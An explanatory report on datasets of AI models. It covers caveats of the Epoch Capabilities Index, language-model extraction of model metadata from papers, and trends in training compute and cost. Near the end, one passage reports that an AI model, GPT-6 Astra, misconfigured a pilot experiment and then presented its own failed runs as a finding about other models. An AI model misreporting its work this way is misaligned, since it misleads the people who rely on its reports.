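The most common objection is that no single number can describe a model's abilities. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. But on software engineering benchmarks, Astra scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167, so someone choosing a model to write programs could pick the wrong one by relying on the overall score.

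Ho and colleagues accept that the assumption is false and say they wanted to see how well the simplest version would work. Their prediction errors show some specialisation. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Epoch AI now publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which partly answers the objection for users who know which of these abilities they need.

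The index also depends on which benchmarks Epoch AI includes, currently 41. Ho and colleagues acknowledge their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without changing the questions or answers. They therefore repeated the analysis 100 times with some benchmarks randomly removed. The median growth rate was 0.54 units a year, close to the original 0.55, and 95 percent of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64.

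This is good evidence that no small group of benchmarks drives the trend, but it does not rule out a bias that most of the benchmarks share. If the full collection favours mathematics, a random selection from it usually will too. When Epoch AI launched the index, it planned to let users choose their own set of benchmarks (*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*), but scores from different sets are not interchangeable. Anthropic has an internal version of the index that relies mostly on Anthropic's own tests, and the methods page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* warns against comparing that version's scores directly with the public ones.

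Some of the benchmarks may also be faulty. If 10 percent of a test's answer key is wrong, even a perfect model will score about 90 percent, and the equation will count the missing points as a lack of ability. Epoch AI has started to review benchmarks for such problems. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported four new verdicts in *The Epoch Brief*, with one benchmark verified and three found to be flawed. Four other benchmarks did not come with enough information to judge.

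Selective reporting could raise a model's score if Epoch AI relied on developers' announcements. Epoch AI says it also runs its own tests and uses independent leaderboards, which publish results whether or not they are favourable to the developer. Ho and colleagues looked for remaining bias by comparing nine recent benchmarks on which developers had reported scores with ten on which they had not. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the first set, equal to two to three months of progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences of that size.

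The comparison makes a large bias across all models unlikely, but it could easily miss one company that trained heavily for a few tests. It also provides little evidence about developers' unpublished results, because many of the scores came from Epoch AI or from leaderboards. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise more aggressively for benchmarks. If so, the index understates how far those models lag behind closed ones.

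### Scores that change after publication

The program estimates all the abilities together, so a new result for one model can change another model's score, as happened to model C in the example. Lee's score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra had risen to 169 by November 2026, and Claude Fable 5.1's score had risen from 164 to 166 by late October. Anyone who copies an index value into a dataset should also record the date.

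Changes to the method can also change the scores. In November Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian version, which estimates how probable different levels of ability are for each model. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says this makes the uncertainty estimates better justified and allows direct comparisons between models. For example, Astra has a 72 percent probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. For models stronger than GPT-4, the switch changed scores by only about 1 point on average.

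Perfect scores are a problem for any method based on this curve, because no finite ability gives an expected score of exactly 100 percent. An analyst may replace 100 percent with a slightly lower number, but the result depends on the number chosen. With a slope of 1, a score of 99 percent puts a model 4.6 units above the test's difficulty, and 99.9 percent puts it 6.9 units above. Tim H (2026) raised this problem within days of the switch, in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. More models will reach 100 percent as benchmarks saturate, so a record of an index value should include the version of the method as well as the date.

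## MeXtract: language models that read papers and fill in the record

AxCell, a program built by the developers of Papers with Code, was designed to extract only benchmark results. A language model can read a paper and try to fill in every field of a model record at once. In October 2025, Alyafeai and colleagues tested how well this works, using several general-purpose models and MeXtract, a set of three small language models they trained for the task.

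### Sixteen fields and 21 papers

A MeXtract model receives the text of a paper, a schema, and guidelines that define each field. It returns the record in a text format that other programs can read. The schema for AI models has 16 fields:

| Field | Permitted entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Name of the model family, up to five words |
| Number of parameters | A number from 1 to 1,000, for the largest variant |
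| Unit | Million, billion or trillion |
| Type | Base, code or chat |
| Think | Whether it is a reasoning model |
| Version | A number |
| Models | One to ten variants, each with its own name, size, unit, type and reasoning status |
| Licence | One entry from a fixed list |
| Year | 1900 to 2025 |
| Benchmarks | One to 64 names |
| Architecture | One of "Transformer", "MoE" (mixture-of-experts), three other designs, "Hybrid" or "other" |
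| Context | Number of tokens |
| Language | Monolingual, bilingual or multilingual |
| Provider | Company or organisation, up to five words |
| Modality | Kind of data, such as text or images |
| Paper link | Web address |

For the test, Alyafeai and colleagues chose 21 papers about the most popular models on Hugging Face, including models for images and sound. Kimi K2, a large model from Moonshot AI, filled in the fields. The researchers then reviewed its answers by hand and marked whether each value appeared in the paper.

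These papers extend an earlier test of the same kind for datasets. *MOLE* (Alyafeai, Al-Shaibani and Ghanem, 2025) introduced that test with 52 hand-annotated papers. By the time of MeXtract, the test had 126 papers, with 21 in each of six language groups.

The MeXtract models are versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. To get training examples, the researchers collected about 104,000 papers, used a language model to pick out those that introduce datasets, and kept at most 350 per language group. Kimi K2 then filled in the records, and the researchers dropped the failures, leaving 1,889 examples. None of these used the schema for AI models, so the 21 model papers test whether MeXtract can also fill in unfamiliar fields.

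### Scoring BERT's record

Each field gets a score between 0 and 1. Fields with a fixed list of options need an exact match, and short free text gets partial credit for similar spelling. Numbers and lists have their own formulas:

number score = 1 − |correct − entered| / (larger of the two)

list score = items in both lists / length of the longer list

Because the schema separates a number from its unit, the size of an error and its cost can be very different. These are the scores for four possible entries for BERT, whose correct size in the answer key is 340 million parameters:

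| Entry | Number | Unit | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million | 1 | 1 | None |
| 336 million | 0.99 | 1 | About 1 percent |
| 110 million | 0.32 | 1 | Three times too small |
| 340 billion | 1 | 0 | 1,000 times too large |

For BERT-Large, which has 340 million parameters, entering BERT-Base's 110 million loses 0.68 points and entering 340 billion loses 1 point, although the first figure is wrong by a factor of about 3 and the second by a factor of 1,000. If the other 15 fields were right, the record with 340 billion would still average 94 percent. On a chart of model sizes, it would show BERT as larger than GPT-3, which came out two years later.

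The formulas can also penalise a correct answer. If the answer key has 1 trillion parameters and a program enters 1,000 billion, the number scores 0.001 and the unit scores zero. A better method would convert both entries to a plain parameter count and measure the gap in orders of magnitude. For BERT, an entry of 110 million would then be about half an order of magnitude too low, and 340 billion would be three orders too high.

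Alyafeai and colleagues subtract 2010 from each year before applying the number formula, which makes small errors lower the score more. Dating BERT to 2019 instead of 2018 scores 0.89, but would score 0.9995 without the subtraction.

BERT's record lists five benchmarks. A program that finds four of them and adds nothing scores 0.8, while one that finds all five but adds five wrong names scores 0.5. If list items have to match exactly, "SQuAD 1.1" would not match "SQuAD v1.1".

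### Precision, recall and the missing licence

Alyafeai and colleagues average the field scores in two ways. What they call recall covers only the fields whose values are in the paper, and precision covers all the fields. They then combine the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a program gets every value in BERT's record right except the licence, which is the only value missing from the paper. Its recall is then 100 percent, its precision is 94 percent and its F1 is 97 percent.

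Precision was lower than recall for every model tested, at 72.0 against 74.6 for the largest MeXtract model. Alyafeai and colleagues explain that models may invent values missing from the paper. But the scoring does not reward caution. The schema allows "unknown" as a licence, yet the answer key for BERT has Apache-2.0. A program that reads the paper and answers "unknown" scores zero, the same as for a wrong licence, while one that guesses Apache-2.0 gets full marks.

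Licences were hard mainly because the models had only the paper to work from. In *MOLE*, Alyafeai and colleagues found that models did worst on a group of fields that includes the licence and links. The best model scored 58 on that group and 82 on the easiest one. Every model's overall score improved when it could also read the page that hosts the dataset, though Google's Gemma 3 27B gained only 1.6 points.

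MeXtract's list of licences is also better suited to datasets than to AI models. Most entries are Creative Commons licences, and the list omits Meta's licence for Llama and Google's for Gemma, so the right entry for those models is "custom". In *MOLE*, the software replaced any answer not on the list with the most similar listed one. Applied to AI models, that step could replace a restrictive custom licence with a standard permissive one and leave no record of the change.

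### Results on model papers

The table compares average F1 scores on the six groups of dataset papers with scores on the 21 model papers:

| Model | Dataset papers | Model papers |
|---|---|---|
| MeXtract, 3 billion parameters | 75.4 | 60.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion, without the extra training | 56.8 | 59.1 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 45.3 | 56.0 |
| NuExtract 2.0, 8 billion | 55.5 | 53.7 |
| MeXtract, 1.5 billion | 72.6 | 52.1 |
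| MeXtract, 0.5 billion | 69.7 | 32.4 |

Training on dataset papers raised the 3-billion model's score by almost 19 points on dataset papers but by only 1.1 points on model papers. The model-paper test has 336 values (16 fields for each of 21 papers), so 1.1 points is about four correct answers, which is too few to show that the training helped. The smallest MeXtract model does well on familiar fields and badly on new ones. Alyafeai and colleagues give no score for that model before this training, so it is unclear whether the training helped or harmed it on model papers.

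Much larger general-purpose models did better overall. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0, Kimi K2 80.7 and xAI's Grok 4 81.5. These scores are averages over seven groups, only one of which is model papers, so the published figures don't show how well large models extract the fields of a model record. A model that scored 84 on dataset papers and 60 on model papers would have about the same average as Kimi K2.

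The models produced well-formed output much more easily than correct output. The 3-billion-parameter MeXtract model kept within the length limits for 99 percent of fields. The 4-billion-parameter version of NuExtract, a commercial extraction tool, did so for 96 percent, but its F1 score was only 45.5. Valid values in every field are therefore very weak evidence that the values are right.

Popular models also make an easy test, because a language model may know BERT's size from its own training data and answer from memory. Alyafeai and colleagues checked for this by comparing Qwen2.5's scores on papers from 2023, 2024 and 2025, which were about 58 in each year. That is mildly reassuring, but it is only weak evidence about famous models, because 126 of the 147 papers in the full test are about datasets.

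### Limits of the design

The researchers cut each paper so that the input and output together fit within 8,192 tokens. They reserve 2,048 for the output, which leaves 6,144 for the schema, the guidelines and the paper. At a typical three-quarters of a word per token, fewer than 4,600 words of the paper fit.

Part of a dataset paper may be enough for a strong model. In *MOLE*, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o still did well with only a quarter of the usual text, although scores for the Llama and Claude models fell sharply. Cutting model papers is riskier because important details can come late. Devlin and colleagues, for example, mention BERT's shorter training passages only in the appendix.

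Several fields would also cause trouble in a dataset of recent models. For example, one field allows either "Transformer" or "MoE", but DeepSeek-V3 is both. If its record says "MoE", a search for Transformers will miss it. Two separate fields would solve this, one for the basic design and one for whether the model uses experts.

The schema has no field for active parameters, so a compute estimate based on DeepSeek-V3's record would have to use the total parameter count and come out far too high. It also has no fields for training tokens, hardware or training compute, and it lists benchmarks without their scores. It would be more useful for a searchable catalogue than for studying growth in compute.

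The limit of ten variants is enough for the eight sizes of Qwen3, but not for separate entries for the base and chat versions of each size. A program that reached the limit would have to leave out some variants, and the record has no place to note the omission.

People who compile data by hand make similar mistakes. In *MOLE*, Alyafeai and colleagues list DeepSeek-V3, one of the models they tested, at 685 billion parameters, which is the size of the download rather than of the main model.

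### Programs with narrower tasks

Older extraction programs search for fixed patterns of words and numbers. *A Reproducible, Scalable Pipeline for Synthesizing Autoregressive Model Literature* (Alpay, Kilictas and Alakkad, 2025) uses rules that recognise phrases such as "learning rate 0.001" or "3-layer LSTM". To find results, the program looks for numbers near the names of measures such as "accuracy". It can process 1,000 papers in about 40 minutes on an ordinary eight-core processor.

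The program was tested on 50 hand-labelled papers. For training settings, 87 percent of the items it extracted were correct and it found 89 percent of those it should have, for an F1 score of 0.88. For results, 81 percent were correct and it found 86 percent, for an F1 score of 0.83. Almost one in five extracted results was wrong, which is a serious weakness for benchmark data because a number next to "accuracy" may belong to a rival model in the same table.

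Without the hand-written rules, the program's F1 score fell from 0.88 to 0.62. It also failed on PDF files with unusual character encodings and picked up false settings from papers with a lot of mathematical notation. Its scores can't be compared with MeXtract's because the fields, papers and scoring formulas all differ.

Alpay and colleagues also used extracted settings to retrain three published models. One, a small language model called AWD-LSTM, reached a perplexity of 66.5, compared with 65.8 in the original paper. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Retraining is a demanding check of all the settings together, but it would cost far too much for a large modern model.

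Epoch AI uses its language model for a much narrower task, identifying number formats. The 4 percent error rate comes from only 192 models, so the true rate could be roughly 2 to 8 percent. Questions with a few fixed answers are good candidates for automation, but the same error rate should not be expected for parameter counts, where a program has to choose among variants and definitions.

Another method predicts missing fields without reading the paper. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* analyses the configuration files of 317,133 models on Hugging Face. When developers adapt an existing model, they tend to remove general settings and add ones specific to their task. Classifiers use these changes, together with the tags on the model's page, to predict five fields, including the licence and how the developer reused the model. This could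 work well for technical properties, but a licence is the developer's legal choice, so a predicted licence needs to be labelled as predicted.

### Modelpedia and its record of refusals

Papers published after a model's release can add to what its developers reported. *Modelpedia* (2026) describes a catalogue of 1,026 such findings. A language model with 27 billion parameters extracted them from papers accepted in 2024 and 2025 at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. To reduce computation, the catalogue's creators first ranked papers by keywords in their abstracts and reviews, then processed only about the top 15 percent.

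The language model must quote the paper for each model, dataset or method it names. An ordinary program then checks whether the main words of the quotation appear in the paper's text. Another step matches different names for the same thing, such as "GPT-4o" and "ChatGPT-4o", so that one model does not get two entries.

The language model must also log what it left out and why, so that a reviewer can tell a deliberate omission from an oversight. One paper, for example, reports on models trained to imitate ChatGPT and also uses GPT-4 as a judge. The catalogue includes one finding from the paper, about GPT-4's judgements. The log lists the results on the imitation models as refused, because those models were created for the paper and the catalogue covers only models that already existed.

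Claude Opus 5 then checked the catalogue. It confirmed all 1,026 findings, but in about 20 percent of cases its answer differed slightly from the record on the "key metric", the main measurement behind a finding. That field is the most likely to contain a number, and numeric fields matter most in a model record. The confirmation is weak evidence of accuracy, because no human-checked sample shows how often Opus 5 would notice a false finding. The compilers also did not measure how many findings the program missed.

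### Tests with 2026 models

The most detailed recent test covers papers about datasets. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 language models could fill in the 30 fields of Croissant, a standard format for describing datasets. Ten fields are basic, such as name and licence, and the other 20 include how people collected and labelled the data. The main results come from 88 papers, and at least three people checked each value in the answer key.

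In this test, a blank is the right answer if the paper does not contain the information, which is a fairer rule than MeXtract's for judging how well a program reads. Blanks make up 28 percent of the values in the answer key. Only 24 percent of the hand-checked papers state a licence, so a program working from the paper alone should leave that field blank about three-quarters of the time.

The best score, out of 1, was 0.709, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.699 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.665, while an open-weight Qwen model with 35 billion parameters reached 0.634. Arda and colleagues also compared a single reading of the whole paper with four methods that split the work into steps. These are the scores with Claude Sonnet 4.6:

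| Method | Score | Documented values left blank |
|---|---|---|
| One pass over the whole paper | 0.709 | 2.4% |
| An agent that chooses its own steps | 0.652 | 13.4% |
| Five calls, each for some of the fields | 0.647 | 10.9% |
| Extraction, self-criticism and a check of quotations | 0.624 | 14.8% |
| Selection of relevant passages, then extraction | 0.566 | 12.9% |

The last column covers only the 20 descriptive fields. The single pass was also the best method with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the other methods cost between 1.2 and 7.8 times as much per paper. The worst method was the only one that left out part of the paper during extraction, which is further reason to doubt the 8,192-token limit.

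Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the first draft of the answer key. When annotators found fault with a value in the draft, the most common reason was that it was incomplete (43 percent). Another 19.5 percent of the faults were correct information in the wrong field, and only 9.7 percent were made-up values. In a model record, a wrong-field mistake would be entering the total training time for a model family as the time for one variant, even though every word and number in the entry could come from the paper.

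Arda and colleagues also measured how much a machine-written draft influences an answer key. The original key started from drafts by Sonnet 4.5, and they had people make a second key for ten papers starting from drafts by GPT-5.4. On these papers, GPT-5.4 scored 0.673 against the original key and 0.930 against the second, while Sonnet 4.5 fell from 0.824 to 0.634. Three people reviewed each value in both keys, so human review did not remove the advantage of the model that wrote the drafts. The ranking of the other models barely changed.

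This result casts doubt on Kimi K2's score in the MeXtract test, because Kimi K2 drafted the answers for the 21 model papers. A gain of 26 points on one-seventh of the papers would add almost 4 points to its overall average, and Kimi K2 led Gemini 2.5 Pro by only 1.7 points. The MeXtract models may also have benefited, since they were trained on Kimi K2's answers.

Newer models may well extract fields more accurately than those in *CroissantMiner*, but Epoch AI's tests of broader office work give a reason for caution. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65 percent of the requirements on average across tasks that staff do regularly. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a token limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer, and then presented the failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Epoch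 AI has partly automated one task, making basic charts.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees. The paper's tasks are harder and more open-ended than copying a parameter count, so the results are weak evidence about error rates in extraction. But they show that a model can misinterpret its own mistakes, so it is risky to rely on a model's own account of how reliable its entries are.

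### A procedure for extracting model records

The evidence favours giving a strong model the whole paper, including the appendices, and asking for all the fields at once. For licences and release dates, the program also needs the download page and the announcement. Each field left blank should come with a reason, such as "not in the paper" or "several values, none clearly right".

Every value should come with a short quotation and its location in the paper, so that an ordinary program can check that the quotation is there. If it is missing, a person should review the value. The method in *CroissantMiner* that deleted longer answers without a matching quotation also left more documented values blank than any other method, partly because of its cautious instructions. A genuine quotation can still accompany a wrong value, as when a compiler enters the chip-hours for the whole Llama 2 family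 under its largest model.

Range checks are best at catching large errors. The program should convert each size to a plain number of parameters, then compare it with a count calculated from the model's layers and width. For BERT-Large that count is about 333 million, so an entry of 340 billion would stand out. The program can also compare a compute estimate based on parameters and tokens with one based on chip-hours. It makes sense to review an entry if the two estimates differ by more than a factor of three, the range that Epoch AI allows for its "Confident" label. This would catch the use of DeepSeek-V3's total parameters, but not the Llama 2 mistake, which less than doubles the estimate.

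Extreme values should be checked, never deleted automatically, because a filter that removed outliers could have discarded GPT-3, one of the most important records in any such dataset.

A second, independent pass can catch many of the smaller errors. It should use a model from another developer and should not see the first set of answers. Suppose each pass gets 10 percent of values wrong. The benefit depends on how often the two make the same mistake:

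| | Unrelated errors | Half of each pass's errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 85% |
| One right, one wrong | 18% | 10% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 5% |

The example assumes that when both models are wrong, they give the same wrong answer. For 1,000 papers with 16 fields each, unrelated errors would leave 2,880 disagreements for people to settle and 160 errors that nobody notices. Shared errors would leave only 1,600 disagreements but 800 unnoticed errors, so more agreement can mean a worse dataset. Two models are especially likely to share an error when the paper itself is ambiguous, such as when a model family has several sizes that could reasonably be recorded.

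People should review every disagreement, failed quotation and extreme value, with both answers and the relevant passages in front of them. They should also check a random sample of the values on which the two passes agreed, finding each value in the paper before they see the program's answer, which can influence them. If they check 300 agreed values and find no errors, the error rate among all agreed values is probably below 1 percent. If they find 15, it is probably about 5 percent, and the compilers need to improve the guidelines or review more of the records by hand.

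## From records to trends: compute growth, training cost and model counts

The best-known result from datasets of AI models is the growth rate of training compute. Published doubling times for the years since 2012 range from 3.4 months to more than two years. Over three years, compute grows about 1,500-fold if it doubles every 3.4 months, but less than threefold if it doubles every two years. The estimates differ mostly because researchers recorded different models, covered different years and used different criteria to decide which models were at the frontier.

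### Fifteen systems and a 3.4-month doubling time

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez made the first widely used estimate of growth in training compute in 2018, in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. They chose fairly well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail for an estimate. AlphaGo Zero, a program from October 2017 that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, an image-recognition network from September 2012. That is 18 doublings in 61 months, or one about every 3.4 months.

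Amodei and Hernandez counted operations where they could and otherwise estimated compute from the chips used and the training time. The two methods gave 4.7 × 10¹⁷ and 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for AlexNet. Other values were rougher, such as the one for Google's translation system. They judged that the production version had taken 10 to 100 times as much compute as the training run described in the paper, so they multiplied that run's compute by 32, the geometric mean. The true value could be about three times higher or lower, but that makes little difference on a chart that spans more than five orders of magnitude.

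The selection rule matters much more. Amodei and Hernandez left the original Transformer out of the trend and listed it separately, among important recent results that had used modest amounts of compute. It had used about 15 times as much compute as AlexNet, so a line from AlexNet to the Transformer has a doubling time of more than 14 months. The 3.4-month figure describes how quickly compute grew in the experiments that used the most of it, and is weak evidence about influential research in general.

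The 3.4-month doubling time also failed as a forecast. At that rate, the compute used in the largest training run should have grown by a factor of about 550 between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, released 31 months later. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov found that GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, and put the doubling time from 2018 to 2020 at more than two years. The older figure still stayed in use. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) mentions a report from the same year that extended the 3.4-month trend to project training costs and concluded that the growth was unsustainable.

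### Three eras and 123 systems

Sevilla and colleagues put the number of systems behind the 2018 estimate at 15. Their own dataset, an early version of Epoch AI's database, had 123. They mostly used notability tests like Epoch AI's current ones, but relied on their own judgement for models from 2020 onwards, which were harder to assess that way. These are their main results:

| Period | Models | Doubling time | 95 percent interval |
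|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | 19, all sizes | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| 2010 to 2022 | 72 of regular scale | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| September 2015 to 2022 | 16 of large scale | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

The first rate is close to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The study rounds the doubling time for the first rate to 20 months in its abstract and 18 in its conclusion, so people quoting the study can give different numbers.

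To get the intervals, Sevilla and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples from their data, fitted a line to each and measured how much the slopes varied. They also multiplied each compute value by a random number between one-half and two, because two methods of estimating the same model's compute typically differed by that much.

The large-scale group is the most debatable part. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the unusually large models by eye, then looked for a numerical rule that reproduced their choice. They settled on models at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for their time, on a logarithmic scale. Lower thresholds, which put up to 32 models in the group, gave doubling times of up to 11.6 months. The threshold therefore matters little compared with the decision to split the data, since all the models from 2016 to 2022 together have a doubling time of 6.7 months.

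Sevilla and colleagues also tested why their doubling time differed from OpenAI's. For the period from AlexNet to AlphaZero, a December 2017 successor to AlphaGo Zero, they had 31 models, about twice OpenAI's sample. These gave a doubling time of 3.7 months, with an interval from 2.8 to 6.2. This was close to OpenAI's result, so sample size was not the main reason for the difference. Extending the period to February 2022 raised the doubling time to 5.7 months.

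Strangely, the later years on their own also show faster growth than the whole period:

| Period | Models | Doubling time | Fitted line runs from | to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 31 | 3.7 months | 10¹⁶ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 62 | 4.5 months | 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 10²³ FLOP |
| Whole period | 93 | 5.7 months | 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | 7 × 10²² FLOP |

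Growth can be faster within each period than overall because the second trend line starts 20 times lower than the first one ends. The first period ends just after a few very large game-playing systems, which raise the end of its line. Splitting a dataset next to its outliers can produce this effect.

Two of those systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, have a large effect on the trend in record-setting models, meaning those that used more compute than any before them. With both included, seven models set records from 2016 to 2022. Excluding them raises the count to nine, because later models no longer need more compute than AlphaGo Zero to set a record. It also raises the R² of the fitted line from 0.66 to 0.93 and shortens the doubling time from 8.5 to 7.5 months.

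### Two definitions of the frontier

By May 2024 Epoch AI had 333 compute estimates for notable models released since 2010, compared with 98 in the 2022 study. It refitted the trend and changed its definition of a frontier model, which had been based on comparing a model with others from around the same time. Under the new top-ten rule, a model counts as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released.

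On the same data, the old definition gives growth of 3.7 times a year and the new one 5.3 times. Their 90 percent intervals, 3.4 to 4.0 and 4.9 to 5.7, do not overlap. The estimates differ partly because many small new models can lower the average under the old definition, letting less exceptional models count as large, while the new definition's threshold never falls. Changing the new definition's cut-off has little effect, as every choice from the top five to the top 20 models gave growth of between 5.15 and 5.44 times a year.

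The estimated growth rate still depends on the starting year. Epoch AI found strong evidence that frontier compute growth slowed around 2018, to about 4.2 times a year. That figure excludes the two AlphaGo systems because most of their compute went into simulating games. Including them lowers it to 3.3 times a year.

Selecting only language models also affects the measured growth rate. The training compute of notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year between June 2017 and May 2024, about as fast as OpenAI's old trend. But language models started small and caught up with the largest models of other kinds around 2020. After that, the training compute of the ten largest language models grew about fivefold a year. The faster rate mostly reflects this catching up, so it would be a poor basis for a forecast.

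In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gave growth of five times a year since 2020 for the five largest language models, a doubling time of 5.2 months. Epoch AI puts the 90 percent interval at four to six times. The table compares the main estimates:

| Source | Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 15 high-compute systems | 2012 to 2018 | 11.5 times | 3.4 months |
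| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | Regular scale | 2010 to 2022 | 4.3 times | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | Large scale | 2015 to 2022 | 2.3 times | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | All notable models | 2010 to 2024 | 4.1 times | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Top ten at release | 2010 to 2024 | 5.3 times | 5.0 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Top ten, without AlphaGo | 2018 to 2024 | 4.2 times | 5.8 months |
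| Epoch AI, 2024 | Notable language models | 2017 to 2024 | 9.5 times | 3.7 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Top five language models | 2020 to 2026 | 5 times | 5.2 months |

Estimates of growth in training compute for broad groups of models over long periods have settled at four to five times a year. Epoch AI checked this range by extending the line from GPT-3, which took 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020. At four to five times a year, the largest model of March 2023 would take 1 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵. GPT-4 was already in the data behind the growth rates, so this is not a real forecast. Using only models from before GPT-3, Epoch AI got rates of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 for frontier models. Extending the line at those rates gives 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023, a ninefold range that includes GPT-4.

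The newest part of the trend is the least certain. The largest known training run listed by Epoch AI is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4's release in July 2025, it would have reached about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026. Developers now publish too little for anyone to confirm or rule out a run of that size from the records.

### Training cost: from 796 models to 41

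Estimating training cost takes more information than estimating compute, so the samples are smaller. For *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) started with the 796 notable models then in Epoch AI's database. They kept models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023 that had a compute estimate, and dropped fine-tuned versions of models already on the list, which left 276. Of these, 41 were in the top ten by compute when they were released.

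The main method calculates the cost of a training run as the value its hardware lost during the run, plus electricity. Cottier and colleagues assumed that chips lose about 28 percent of their value in a year as better ones appear, so the hardware cost of a one-month run is a little under 3 percent of the hardware's starting value. They added 23 percent to the price of the servers to cover the network connecting them. For runs with no published training time, they used the median of the known values, 33 days, to estimate when the run had started and how much value the hardware had already lost.

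By this method, the cost of training a frontier model grew 2.4 times a year, with a 90 percent interval from 2.0 to 2.9. Cottier and colleagues repeated the analysis in several ways:

| Method or subset | Models | Growth per year | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware value and energy | 41 | 2.4 times | 2.0 to 2.9 |
| The same, without Google's TPU chips | 22 | 3.0 times | 2.4 to 3.7 |
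| Cloud rental prices | 36 | 2.5 times | 2.1 to 3.1 |
| Purchase price of the hardware | 40 | 2.5 times | 2.1 to 3.0 |

The growth rate that Cottier and colleagues found for training cost barely depends on how they priced the computing, but it does depend on whose models they included. Google does not sell TPUs, so they had to estimate what each chip cost the company. Their estimates for one version ranged from about $2,200 to about $12,100. Leaving out the models that rely on these estimates removes almost half the sample and significantly raises the growth rate. The smaller sample has better price data but omits much of the work of Google, one of the largest developers.

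The cost of a single model depends much more on how cost is defined. For GPT-4, the final training run cost about $40 million by the main method. Hardware costs for all of its development, including experiments, were about $90 million, and buying the hardware would have cost about $800 million. Estimates based on rental prices are, on average, about twice as high as those from the main method. A chart that takes one developer's figure from a news story about hardware purchases and another's from the main method could be wrong by a factor of 20.

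Cottier and colleagues had few published costs to check their estimates against. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B implies a training cost of $1.98 million, while the rental method gave $1.5 million and the main method $0.7 million. The team considers an individual estimate by the main method accurate to within a factor of about three to five.

Epoch AI's November 2026 figures put the growth in training costs at 3.5 times a year. That is above the 2024 interval for all 41 models but within the interval for the 22 models without TPUs. The newer rate fits the other trends on the same page. If compute grows five times a year and cost grows 3.5 times, each dollar must buy about 1.43 times as much compute every year, which is close to Epoch AI's figure of 1.49 times for the yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar since 2023.

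The difference between growth of 2.4 and 3.5 times a year compounds quickly. Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive training run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Starting from the same $40 million for GPT-4, growth of 3.5 times a year would give about $4.7 billion by the same date.

### Counting models above a legal threshold

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Regulators need to know how many models that covers. Errors in individual compute values partly cancel out in a growth rate, but any error that moves a model across the threshold changes the count.

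Around the middle of 2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it estimated were trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. It labelled nine of these estimates high-precision, 14 low-precision and ten speculative. Eight of the speculative ones give no compute figure. OpenAI's o1, for example, is on the list because it was probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o and OpenAI had enough chips. Another 22 models are probably below the threshold, but Epoch AI could not confidently rule them out.

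Six of the 33 models are between 1.0 × 10²⁵ and 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so lowering every estimate by 20 percent would remove all six from the count. Inflection-2.5 is the most borderline case. Its developer said it used 40 percent of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI entered 1.0 × 10²⁵ instead because the model did better than its predecessor, which had used that much. When Epoch AI tested compute estimates based on benchmark scores against known values, they were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

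In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how the number of frontier AI models would grow. They fitted their forecast to data on 296 notable models from 2017 to 2023, leaving out 2024 because Epoch AI was probably still adding models from that year.

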